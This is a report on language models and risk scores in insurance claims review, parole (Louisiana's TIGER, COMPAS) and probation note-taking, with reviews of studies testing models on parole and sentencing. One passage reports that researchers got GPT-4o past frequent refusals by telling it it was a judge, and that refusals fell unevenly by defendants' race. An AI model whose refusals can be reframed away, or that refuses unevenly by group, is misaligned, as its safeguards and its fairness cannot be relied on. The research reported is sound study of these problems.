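Reading medical records is probably the most useful task a language model does in claims review. A request for back surgery may come with 200 pages of notes, and the policy may require six weeks of physical therapy first. The model searches the notes for evidence of that therapy. If the only evidence is a handwritten line on a scanned page, the model may miss it and report that the patient had no therapy, and a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it.

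The model can also draft the denial letter after a reviewer has decided the claim. Patients use that letter to work out what to argue on appeal. Suppose the reviewer refused the surgery because the scan showed little damage, but the model writes a fluent letter attributing the denial to missing therapy. The patient then spends a month collecting therapy records that won't change the outcome.

The model may also recommend a decision, which requires finding the right rule and applying it to the facts. In the banking test by Shi and colleagues, models often failed to apply the rule correctly even when given the right documents. Medical policies differ from bank procedures, though, and models have improved since.

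Property and motor insurers apply the same technology to repair estimates, police reports, photographs and recorded phone calls. Earlier surveys by the US insurance commissioners found that 88 percent of motor insurers in 2022 and 70 percent of home insurers in 2023 were using, planning or exploring AI or machine learning, which the commissioners again defined broadly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Allstate, which sells both kinds of cover, was using language models to write most of its messages to customers about claims. Employees still checked the messages. A wrong date or amount in one could cause a homeowner to miss a deadline, but a clumsy email is less serious than a refusal to pay for a new roof.

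In 2024, Mike Gartner released a public dataset for testing how well models predict the outcomes of health insurance appeals. Such predictions could help a patient decide whether to appeal, but they can't show how a model would treat ordinary requests, because people appeal only a small and unusual share of denials. A better test of a model's coverage decisions would have independent clinicians judge a random sample of complete files without seeing the insurer's decision, and would count wrong denials and wrong approvals separately.

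Wrong denials and wrong approvals need separate counts because a model with high overall accuracy can still be wrong in a large share of its denials. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 requests meet the coverage rules, and a model decides correctly on 95 percent of the requests that qualify and 95 percent of those that don't. It wrongly denies 450 requests, wrongly approves 50, and correctly denies 950. About 32 percent of its 1,400 denials are therefore wrong.

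Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her co-authors analysed the risks and benefits in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They drew on existing research and on ethical reviews of AI tools at Stanford's own hospital system. Their concerns include automation bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and tools that do some tasks badly. Mello told KFF Health News that the team also found "real positives alongside the risks". The most obvious benefit is faster approval of requests that clearly meet the rules.

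Mello is particularly worried about the training data. An AI system trained on an insurer's past decisions learns from what she called "a bad human system", and may repeat or worsen its errors. If the insurer's staff used to refuse a certain drug to patients who qualified for it, a model trained to predict their decisions will refuse it too. The insurer may then test the model against other past decisions, find 98 percent agreement, and call the model accurate.

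The insurer could correct the training data by relabelling every denial that a patient overturned on appeal. At the rates in the Lokken complaint, this would fix 180 of 100,000 denials, and the model would still learn from any other mistakes. Having clinicians re-examine a random sample would work better but cost more. A simple risk score trained on the same decisions would inherit the same errors, but a language model can also write convincing justifications for them.

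### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The US government is running its own trial of AI in prior authorization. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It applies to original Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly and has traditionally required little advance approval.

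The pilot covers a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay. A private technology company handles the requests for approval in each state. A doctor can request approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

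Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. A doctor can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, as often as necessary, or ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. If the patient has the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the normal appeal process applies.

The payment terms have drawn the most criticism. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves on care they stop, so they gain only when a refusal holds. Medicare officials say they will adjust payments for quality and audit the decisions. The right to resubmit also makes careless refusals less profitable, because a request approved on the second attempt saves nothing. But the incentive to refuse is still strongest where patients and doctors are most likely to give up.

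Lower spending in the six states would not by itself prove that WISeR works, because unjustified refusals reduce spending too. The number of requests that succeed when doctors resubmit them would be more informative, but like the 90 percent figure, it leaves out everyone who did not try again. Unlike outside critics, Medicare has the claims of patients in the other 44 states for comparison, and it could pay independent clinicians to check a sample of approvals and refusals.

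### Appeals written by language models

Patients and doctors are using language models too. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health take a denial letter and the patient's details and draft an appeal that cites the plan's terms and medical research. Doctors use similar tools to write the initial requests for treatment. In 2024, a rehabilitation doctor in Illinois told the *New York Times* that his approval rate had risen from about 10 to about 90 percent since he began using one. This is his own estimate, and he may have changed other things at the same time, but it is easy to believe that a letter that used to take an hour now takes a few minutes.

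A language model can invent a study or misstate the patient's history in an appeal letter, just as it can in a denial. The patient bears most of the risk, because an insurer that finds one false citation has a reason to doubt the rest of the letter. Somebody who knows the case has to check the letter, but a patient who couldn't have written it may struggle to do so.

If these tools spread, they will also change what the reversal rate means. As appealing gets easier, more people with weak cases should appeal, along with more people whose claims insurers wrongly denied. The reversal rate could then fall from 90 to 60 percent even if insurers make as many mistakes as before.

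## How does software enter parole decisions, and whom has it harmed?

There appears to be no documented case of a parole board letting a language model decide who goes free, although researchers have tested models in that role and New York lawmakers have proposed a ban. The clearest harm comes from a much simpler tool, a risk score that has kept Louisiana prisoners from getting parole hearings since 2024. Language models affect parole less directly, by writing notes that could end up in a prisoner's file.

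### From file to decision

Where a board has discretion over release, a case usually goes through five steps:

1. The prison authority checks whether the prisoner is eligible, usually from the crime and the time served. In Louisiana, eligibility now also depends on a risk score.
2. Staff put together a file on the crime, the prisoner's record and conduct, and plans for release. Some of the notes behind it may come from a language model.
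3. Someone fills in a risk assessment, and software turns the answers into a score.
4. Board members read the file and usually question the prisoner.
5. They vote and give their reasons, which may be brief.

*Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) compares the parole rules of 35 US states for the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass imprisonment. In 24 states, the test is roughly whether the prisoner will probably obey the law. All 35 boards must consider the seriousness of the crime or the prisoner's criminal record, but only about half of the statutes mention what the prisoner has done since, such as taking courses.

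Most of these boards use a risk score, but they often depart from it, and not necessarily in the prisoner's favor. In Alabama and West Virginia, boards granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended, in every month that Wang examined. Hawaii's law, by contrast, requires its board to release a prisoner whom the assessment rates low-risk, unless an exception applies or the board has good cause to refuse.

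The Parole Board for England and Wales lists applying AI to parole reviews among its research priorities and invites researchers to study it. This doesn't mean that the board uses AI to decide cases.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana's corrections department developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with researchers at Louisiana State University, using a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that the aim was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and flood them with services such as addiction counselling and job training.

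The score is a statistical estimate that doesn't involve a language model. Its inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. ProPublica's account doesn't include the weights or cut-offs, and the corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool.

LSU, the university, describes newer versions for men and women that use logistic regression. This method converts the weighted sum of a person's characteristics, z, into a probability:

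probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a man's other characteristics give z = −1, which means a 27 percent chance of reoffending. If a past parole revocation adds 0.8 to z, the estimate rises to 45 percent. The revocation may be 30 years old, and nothing he does in prison removes it. The developers check their models ten times by fitting them on nine-tenths of the data and testing them on the rest. This is a sensible test of whether the predictions are stable, but it can't show that a score is a good reason to refuse someone a hearing.

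Louisiana officials began using TIGER risk scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. The scores helped some prisoners, such as Theortric Givens, who, according to LSU, left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of a low risk score. Some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high risk rating, while others cared more about what the prisoner had done in prison.

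In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone imprisoned for a crime committed after 1 August. For most people already in prison, another law made a low TIGER rating a condition of getting a hearing. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

Automation bias cannot explain the exclusions, because no board member sees these cases. The law removed the human decision, so a more careful board could not restore it.

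Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when he lost his chance at a parole hearing. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges, and his disciplinary record was clean. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations count heavily in the score, and decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. "It's like walking into a brick wall," he told ProPublica, in answers he dictated to another prisoner because he can't read or write.

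Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. A prison warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with his rating reoffend, he could be one of the 60 who do not. A hearing gives the board some evidence about whether a prisoner is one of the 60, but the 2024 law stops the board from considering it.

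#### How many people has the rule affected?

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high risk ratings. Many of them were not eligible for parole anyway, so this figure overstates how many lost a chance of it, though critics sometimes use it that way. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. That count is a firmer minimum, since it excludes everyone who would have become eligible later or never applied.

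Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) counts 185 people paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48 to 26 percent. At the earlier rate, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Releases fell 78 percent in total, so fewer hearings account for a 60 percent drop and tougher decisions for the rest.

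TIGER explains only some of the missing hearings. The same overhaul requires three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, also points out that reforms in 2017 widened eligibility and that many of the people they covered had already left, making the remaining cases more complex. The lower success rate has other likely causes, including a new requirement for unanimous votes and the governor's appointment of five of the seven board members.

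#### The state's defence

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the board heard 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That drop doesn't rule out a backlog, since a board can fall behind by working more slowly. But even with a backlog, a board could use the score to hear the strongest cases first without barring the others.

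The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, defended the reforms on grounds of public safety, and Landry has said that people released early come back "again and again". But according to state figures, 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended or returned within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full term. Parole supervision did not necessarily cause the difference, because the board chose whom to release. If its choices explain the gap, the old boards were fairly good at choosing people who would not reoffend.

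The TIGER rule was still in force in January 2026. In May, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) reported in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor was seeking $798 million for prisons, 9 percent more in real terms than in the last budget before he took office. They also cite a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons. The forecast covers the whole rollback, including the abolition of parole for new prisoners, so it is little guide to the cost of the TIGER rule alone.

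### COMPAS and the conflict over fairness

Lawyers and researchers also worry that TIGER is harder on Black prisoners, who make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prison population. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, objected to its use of work history and drug convictions. She said Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it more often. Nobody appears to have published TIGER's error rates by race. The dispute over COMPAS, another score, shows how much such figures could settle.

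COMPAS is a commercial risk-scoring product that US courts, prisons and parole boards use. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the Black defendants who faced no new charges, 45 percent had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. Scores that were too low were more common among white defendants.

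Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended by this measure.

Both sets of figures are correct. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
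| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high | 50 | 25 |
| Rated high and reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low | 50 | 75 |
| Rated low and reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is equally calibrated for both groups, since 60 percent of people rated high and 20 percent of people rated low reoffend in each. But someone in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high as such a person in group B. This is because the groups have different base rates, with 40 percent of group A reoffending and 30 percent of group B.

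The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. Let p be the base rate, v the share of highly rated people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders who get a high rating. The false-positive rate, F, which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high, is then

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If two groups have the same v and t but different values of p, they must have different values of F unless the score is perfect (v = 1), which no real score is. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

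A developer could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then the same rating would mean different things depending on a person's race, which would raise legal problems. So someone has to choose which inequality to accept. For a rule that denies people a hearing, the false-positive rate seems more relevant, because false positives are people who stay in prison although they would not have reoffended.

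The base rates are also a problem, because the Broward figures record new charges, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's offending.

### What a prisoner can challenge

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, and that statistics about groups should not decide an individual's sentence.

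In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, partly because Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his. But a judge may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges about the scores' limits, including concerns about accuracy for minority defendants.

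Louisiana's rule would fail that test because it lets the score decide the matter. But *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts and concerns sentencing. Prisoners seeking parole have weaker rights, since the US Supreme Court held in 1979 that there is no constitutional right to release before a valid sentence ends.

Checking the answers in a risk assessment may not help a prisoner much in challenging the score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodriguez, whom New York's board refused parole in 2016. He found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment, but without knowing how the software weighted each answer, he could not show how much the error had changed his score.

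Another prisoner named Rodriguez took the Massachusetts Parole Board to court. He had spent decades in prison for a crime he committed at 16, and the board had repeatedly refused him parole after a risk tool rated him likely to reoffend. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, criticized the ruling in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022). According to EPIC, the board would not say why the tool rated him high-risk or whether anyone had tested it on people imprisoned young. The court held that it could review whether the board had considered factors such as his youth at the time of the crime, but not how. It did not decide whether using the tool violated his rights.

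Prisoners in Louisiana may have a different argument, because the Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the TIGER rule appears to do that. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court asked whether a change in parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Allen's release in 2021 helps the prisoners' argument because it shows that people with moderate ratings could win parole under the old rules. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

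### When software writes the case notes

In England and Wales, the file for a parole review normally includes a probation officer's report. If a released prisoner is sent back to prison for breaking release conditions, that report may draw on notes of their supervision meetings. Justice Transcribe, the Ministry of Justice tool that summarises such meetings, had handled over 1.5 million by mid-September 2026.

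Claims about the time the tool saves vary. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75 percent cut in note-taking time from an early pilot, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues give 50 percent. *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, a press release from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, repeats an official estimate of 450,000 hours a year. At the ministry's assumed saving of ten minutes a meeting, that would take 2.7 million meetings. The tool is used in about 2.3 million meetings a year at its recent rate, so the estimate is plausible if the ten-minute assumption is right.

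No one appears to have published accuracy figures for the probation summaries. The audit office says staff reported better notes, which is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because a fluent note with a missing fact can look better than a rough but complete one. The Ministry of Justice has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. That study could measure transcription errors, but the software can still write a bad summary from a perfect transcript.

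The National, a newspaper, reported in October 2026 that the National Audit Office had found the tool was speeding up decisions in the government's early-release scheme. Neither the press release nor the summary of its case study, *Productivity improvement*, mentions early release. Both describe a tool for recording meetings with people already on probation. Saving officers time might help them cope with the about 4,500 people the scheme is due to release, but that is different from helping to decide who is released.

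#### How an error could reach the board

Suppose Daniel, who is on parole, tells his probation officer, "I thought about drinking last week, but I rang my sister instead." The summary reads, "Daniel reported drinking last week." The officer has nine other appointments that day and saves it without noticing the mistake.

Two months later Daniel misses an appointment and returns to prison. A different officer, who has never met him, searches his case notes for alcohol, finds the sentence and writes in a report for the parole board that he had relapsed. The officer may also enter it in OASys, the probation service's risk assessment, which asks about alcohol misuse. The board would then have two documents that seem to confirm each other, although both take the claim from the same wrong sentence. When Daniel denies drinking, he may appear dishonest.

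If the summary had left out the phone call, the board would not learn that Daniel had resisted a drink or that his sister was helping him. Daniel can read the report and dispute its contents, but he may not know which helpful facts its author never saw.

Justice Transcribe has no documented case like Daniel's. The nearest evidence comes from social work, where staff also hold long, difficult conversations and write records that other people rely on later. In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published interviews with social workers who used AI transcription tools. One described a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Interviews like these can't establish how often such errors happen.

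Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested summaries more systematically in 2025. He took real care records of 617 older people from a London council, created male and female versions that were otherwise identical, and had language models summarise them. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in stronger terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. The tendency to play down a problem therefore varied by model, which is a reason for an agency to test the particular tool it uses. The study covered older people's care, so the size of the effect may not carry over to probation.

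Courts have also found errors in machine-made transcripts. *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces a Virginia judge's order calling one such transcript "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies". The court had never checked or corrected the transcript, and a human reporter had attended the trial.

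*Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that an Indiana appeals court found a worse kind of mistake in July 2026, when it reviewed an official trial transcript that attributed words to the wrong speakers. The transcript gave the prosecution's closing argument to the judge and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. The appeals judges inferred from the errors that generative AI may have helped produce the transcript, but they did not establish this. They could still decide the appeal. In a probation note, a similar mix-up could turn an officer's question about drug use into the client's admission.

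#### Compared with what?

A tool that produces a good draft may well improve the average probation record, because officers also leave things out when they write up the day's meetings from memory at 8pm. The Public Accounts Committee's *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*, a summary of a report by members of Parliament, says that practitioners adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28 percent of cases in 2024, down from 60 percent in 2018–19. About a fifth of probation officer posts were vacant in 2025.

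The same workload makes it harder to check the draft. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that checking can use up some of the time saved, or move the work to someone else. When police in Hertfordshire tried using language models to write witness statements, officers had less to do, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more, because they had to disclose every version. Even if only one summary in 1,000 contained a mistake that mattered, 1.5 million meetings would have produced 1,500 such summaries.

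The ministry is now piloting the technology for pre-sentence reports, which help judges choose a sentence. The tool drafts notes of the interview, and a practitioner reviews them before writing the report. Errors are most likely to be caught at this stage, because the practitioner heard the conversation. A parole board reading the report years later would need the recording to check it, and the recording may no longer exist.

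## How do language models judge when tested on parole and criminal cases?

In experiments, language models often reach the same conclusions as people about parole, reoffending and sentences, and several studies found that their answers vary less than people's. These results don't show that the models judge well, because most of the studies treat past human decisions as the correct answers, and some of those decisions were probably wrong.

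### Parole and reoffending

The most direct test is *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study from Israel published in *Criminal Justice Policy Review*. It compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases of sexual, drug-related and violent crime. The models' recommendations matched the human decisions in 56 to 68 percent of cases. The models also showed a "consistent rehabilitative bias", which presumably means they favoured release or treatment more than the human decision-makers did.

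The study's abstract reports robust patterns across types of offence but gives no agreement rate for each type. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the cases or what information the models received about each prisoner, and both could change what the result means. If the human decision-makers refused 60 percent of these applicants, a program that refused everyone would agree with them 60 percent of the time. If the models received summaries written after the decision, the wording may have contained clues to the outcome.

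Predictions of reoffending are easier to check, because researchers can find out whether police later arrested the person. For *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of ProPublica's figures on COMPAS. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had earlier asked online workers the same question after showing them a short description of each defendant.

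No model did better than the workers' majority vote. The best ones came close to COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. About 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again within two years. The workers and COMPAS predicted reoffending for roughly that share, but all three models predicted it for more, and the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. A court that used the models' predictions to decide whom to detain would have held more people who were not going to reoffend.

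The models' answers matched the workers' for 83 to 87 percent of defendants, but matched COMPAS's for only 60 to 67 percent. COMPAS was about as accurate as the workers, so matching the workers more closely didn't make the models more accurate.

The researchers also added photographs of strangers, matched to the defendants by demographic group. GPT-4o and Llama then predicted reoffending less often and were usually more accurate. But a placeholder image with no race or gender had much the same effect, and so did randomly chosen faces. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image changes the predictions, whatever it shows. However, in the photo tests only, they also told the model that it was a judge deciding how likely the person was to reoffend, because GPT-4o otherwise refused most of the time. That instruction may have changed the predictions instead of the image, though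 neither had anything to do with the defendant.

Telling models to ignore race and other protected characteristics, and to treat discrimination as illegal, improved some models' results and worsened others'. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama almost stopped predicting that defendants would reoffend, and its accuracy fell in nearly every version of the test. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants but less accurate for Black defendants. The instruction also made models refuse to answer more often, and refusals were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants. An agency would therefore have to test such an instruction on the exact model it uses.

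These results describe models from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Newer evidence is limited. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that a language model's predictions added nothing to what the defendants' recorded characteristics already explained about reoffending. However, those characteristics predicted very little in that dataset, so reoffending may have been hard for any model to predict from it.

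*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025) compares how experts and AI models rated invented cases using the HCR-20, a standard guide for assessing the risk of violence. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did, but gave higher risk scores. They put more weight on a person's fixed history, while the experts looked at recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation. The models would probably give a higher score than the experts to a man who committed a violent crime at 20 but has behaved well for 15 years.

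The higher risk scores are hard to reconcile with the "rehabilitative bias" in the Israeli pilot. Perhaps a model can rate someone as dangerous and still recommend supervised release, or perhaps the Israeli decision-makers were stricter than the experts in the other study. The result may also depend on whether the researcher asks for a risk score or a recommendation. That would be a problem for a parole board, which would have to choose one.

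### Sentencing

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. Judges and models sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' sentences varied significantly less and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers take this as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

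A model can be closer than judges are to the judges' average sentence and still be further from the correct one. The study argues that a model closer to that average is closer to any plausible correct sentence, though it acknowledges that nobody knows which sentence is correct. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the correct sentence is 6 years, the judges are off by 2.8 years on average, while the model gives every defendant four years too many.

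Less variation would still be a benefit. In the example, one defendant gets 4 years and another gets 12 for the same crime, only because they had different judges.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used real cases and found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and the courts'. The study suggests that such models could help identify inconsistent sentences. This seems a reasonable way to choose cases for review, but a model's disagreement can't show whether a sentence was wrong, since an unusual sentence may be right for an unusual defendant.

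A better test of fairness is to change a detail that should not matter and see whether the sentence changes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this with 1,100 Chinese court documents. They changed details such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, which produced 177,100 sets of case facts for 16 models. They then measured three things separately:

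- **Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the detail changes.
- **Bias** is a change that tends to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for men.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

To estimate bias, they fitted the equation

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + α × detail + error,

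where the sentence is in months and "detail" is 1 if the altered fact is present and 0 if not. The case effect absorbs everything else about the case, so α measures what the detail adds. If α is 0.1 for being male, a man gets about 10 percent more time than a woman for the same facts, or roughly six extra months on a five-year sentence.

A model can be biased even when it is equally accurate for both groups. In an example from the paper, men and women both received 150-month sentences, but the model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. Both predictions are off by 50 months, so comparing the size of the errors would not reveal the bias.

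Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models, and neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, probably because random changes go in both directions and partly cancel out. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, perhaps because they reproduced the courts' own biases.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran a much smaller test of five models from 2025. One case involved a defendant who stole from patients, and only the defendant's job changed between versions. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor an average sentence of 3.14 years and a receptionist 2.08. For three other models, the gap was about three months or less, and the longer sentence did not always go to the same job. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. In the earlier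 research used as a human benchmark, the higher-status defendant received about eight months more.

Liu ran each prompt only ten times, so small differences between the averages mean little. The variation between runs is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in one employment discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. When Liu asked how likely a death sentence was on a scale from 1 to 10, ratings ranged from 3 to 9. If a judge ran the prompt only once, the defendant would not know whether the answer came from the high or low end of that range.

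### What prisoners say at hearings

A language model can also rate what is said at a hearing without recommending a decision. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, by Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, analysed recordings of 1,659 hearings held in Nevada and Kentucky between 2017 and 2021. GPT-4.1 rated each candidate's statements from 1 to 10 for qualities such as remorse, evasiveness and coherence. The researchers used logistic regression to relate these ratings to the board's decision, after allowing for age, race, type of crime, risk assessment and other factors.

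Each extra point for remorse was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of parole, and each extra point for coherence with a rise of about 5. Each extra point for evasiveness was associated with a fall of about 2 percentage points. Asking for forgiveness did not help. Each extra point for self-serving regret, such as "I lost so much time here in prison", was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points, although the researchers had expected such statements to count against a candidate.

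To check the ratings, five research assistants read 40 hearings and sorted them into high and low remorse. Their majority classification matched GPT-4.1's in 39 of 40 hearings for remorse and 34 of 38 for evasiveness. Agreement was high, but sorting hearings into two groups is much easier than telling a 6 from a 7, and the regression depends on such small differences.

The ratings may also hide bias. Without them in the analysis, Black candidates were about 7 points less likely to get parole than comparable white candidates. When the researchers included them, the gap fell to under 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap may have shrunk because the board was responding to what candidates said. But if GPT-4.1 rates speakers of African American English as less coherent, controlling for coherence would hide part of the racial gap. Büschken and colleagues acknowledge that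 the coherence rating may reflect education, class or race.

The study predicts the board's decisions but has no data on what happened after release, so it can't show whether remorseful candidates reoffend less. A man who speaks well and has practised his apology may get parole more easily than one who is equally safe but inarticulate. A model trained to copy the board would learn to rate the better speaker higher. Büschken and colleagues recommend using such tools to study patterns across many hearings, not to replace the board.

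### Agreement and accuracy

Whether a parole board will release a prisoner, whether he will reoffend and whether he should go free are different questions. The first depends on the board's habits, and the second on his life after prison. The third also requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable and how much punishment the crime deserves, which no dataset can supply. *Man and machine* (2026), a study of AI in judicial decisions, also distinguishes a tool that predicts reoffending from one that predicts it better than judges do.

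A model's rate of agreement with a parole board is a poor measure of its accuracy. Suppose each of 100 cases has a right answer, and the board finds it in 70. A model agrees with the board in 68 cases, the highest rate in the Israeli pilot. The model could be right in as many as 98 cases, if its 32 disagreements include all 30 of the board's mistakes, or in as few as 38, if they all fall on cases that the board got right.

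In general, if h is the share of cases that the board gets right and a is the rate of agreement, the model's accuracy lies between

|h + a − 1| and 1 − |h − a|.

Higher agreement doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always agrees with this board is right in 70 cases and repeats all 30 of the board's mistakes.

There is good evidence that the decisions of at least one parole board, New York's, had little to do with risk. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) used statistical machine learning, not a language model, to predict arrests within three years. They trained their model on 91 facts about each of 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015. Given one man who was arrested again and one who was not, the model rated the first as riskier 79 percent of the time.

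They then applied it to the men the board had refused to parole. The two groups had very similar predicted risks, so the board was apparently keeping many low-risk men in prison and releasing some high-risk ones. The type of crime seems to explain part of this. The board treated murder more severely than burglary, but only about 1 percent of the released men convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary.

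A board may lawfully refuse parole because of how serious the crime was, so these decisions were not necessarily mistakes. But a language model that reproduced them perfectly would be copying a policy on punishment, and an official would be wrong to read its output as a judgment of how dangerous the prisoner is.

### People who never get the chance to reoffend

When a parole board keeps a prisoner in custody, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because only released prisoners have a recorded outcome, or "label".

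Suppose 100 men have identical files. The parole board releases 20, and four of them reoffend. A model trained on these outcomes gives all 100 a risk of 20 percent. But the board met the men, and may have refused the other 80 because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat one of them made during the hearing. The true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of the 80 would have reoffended, to 84 percent, if all of them would have, and the data on the 20 can't narrow that range.

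Laqueur and Copus partly got around this by checking their predictions against 6,784 men whom the board had refused but who later left prison because their sentences ended. The predictions for arrests of any kind were accurate. The predictions for violent felony arrests were too low, at 9 percent compared with an actual 11.7 percent, so the board may have noticed some danger that was not in the records. They also used data from 2017, when the board became more lenient and released 31 percent of applicants instead of about 20 percent. Violent arrests in the first year matched the prediction, but arrests of any kind were somewhat higher than predicted.

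These checks are unusually thorough, but they can't cover everyone. A sentence of 15 years to life has no end date, so if the board keeps refusing a man parole, the first check never includes him. The second includes men with such sentences only if the board released them in 2017.

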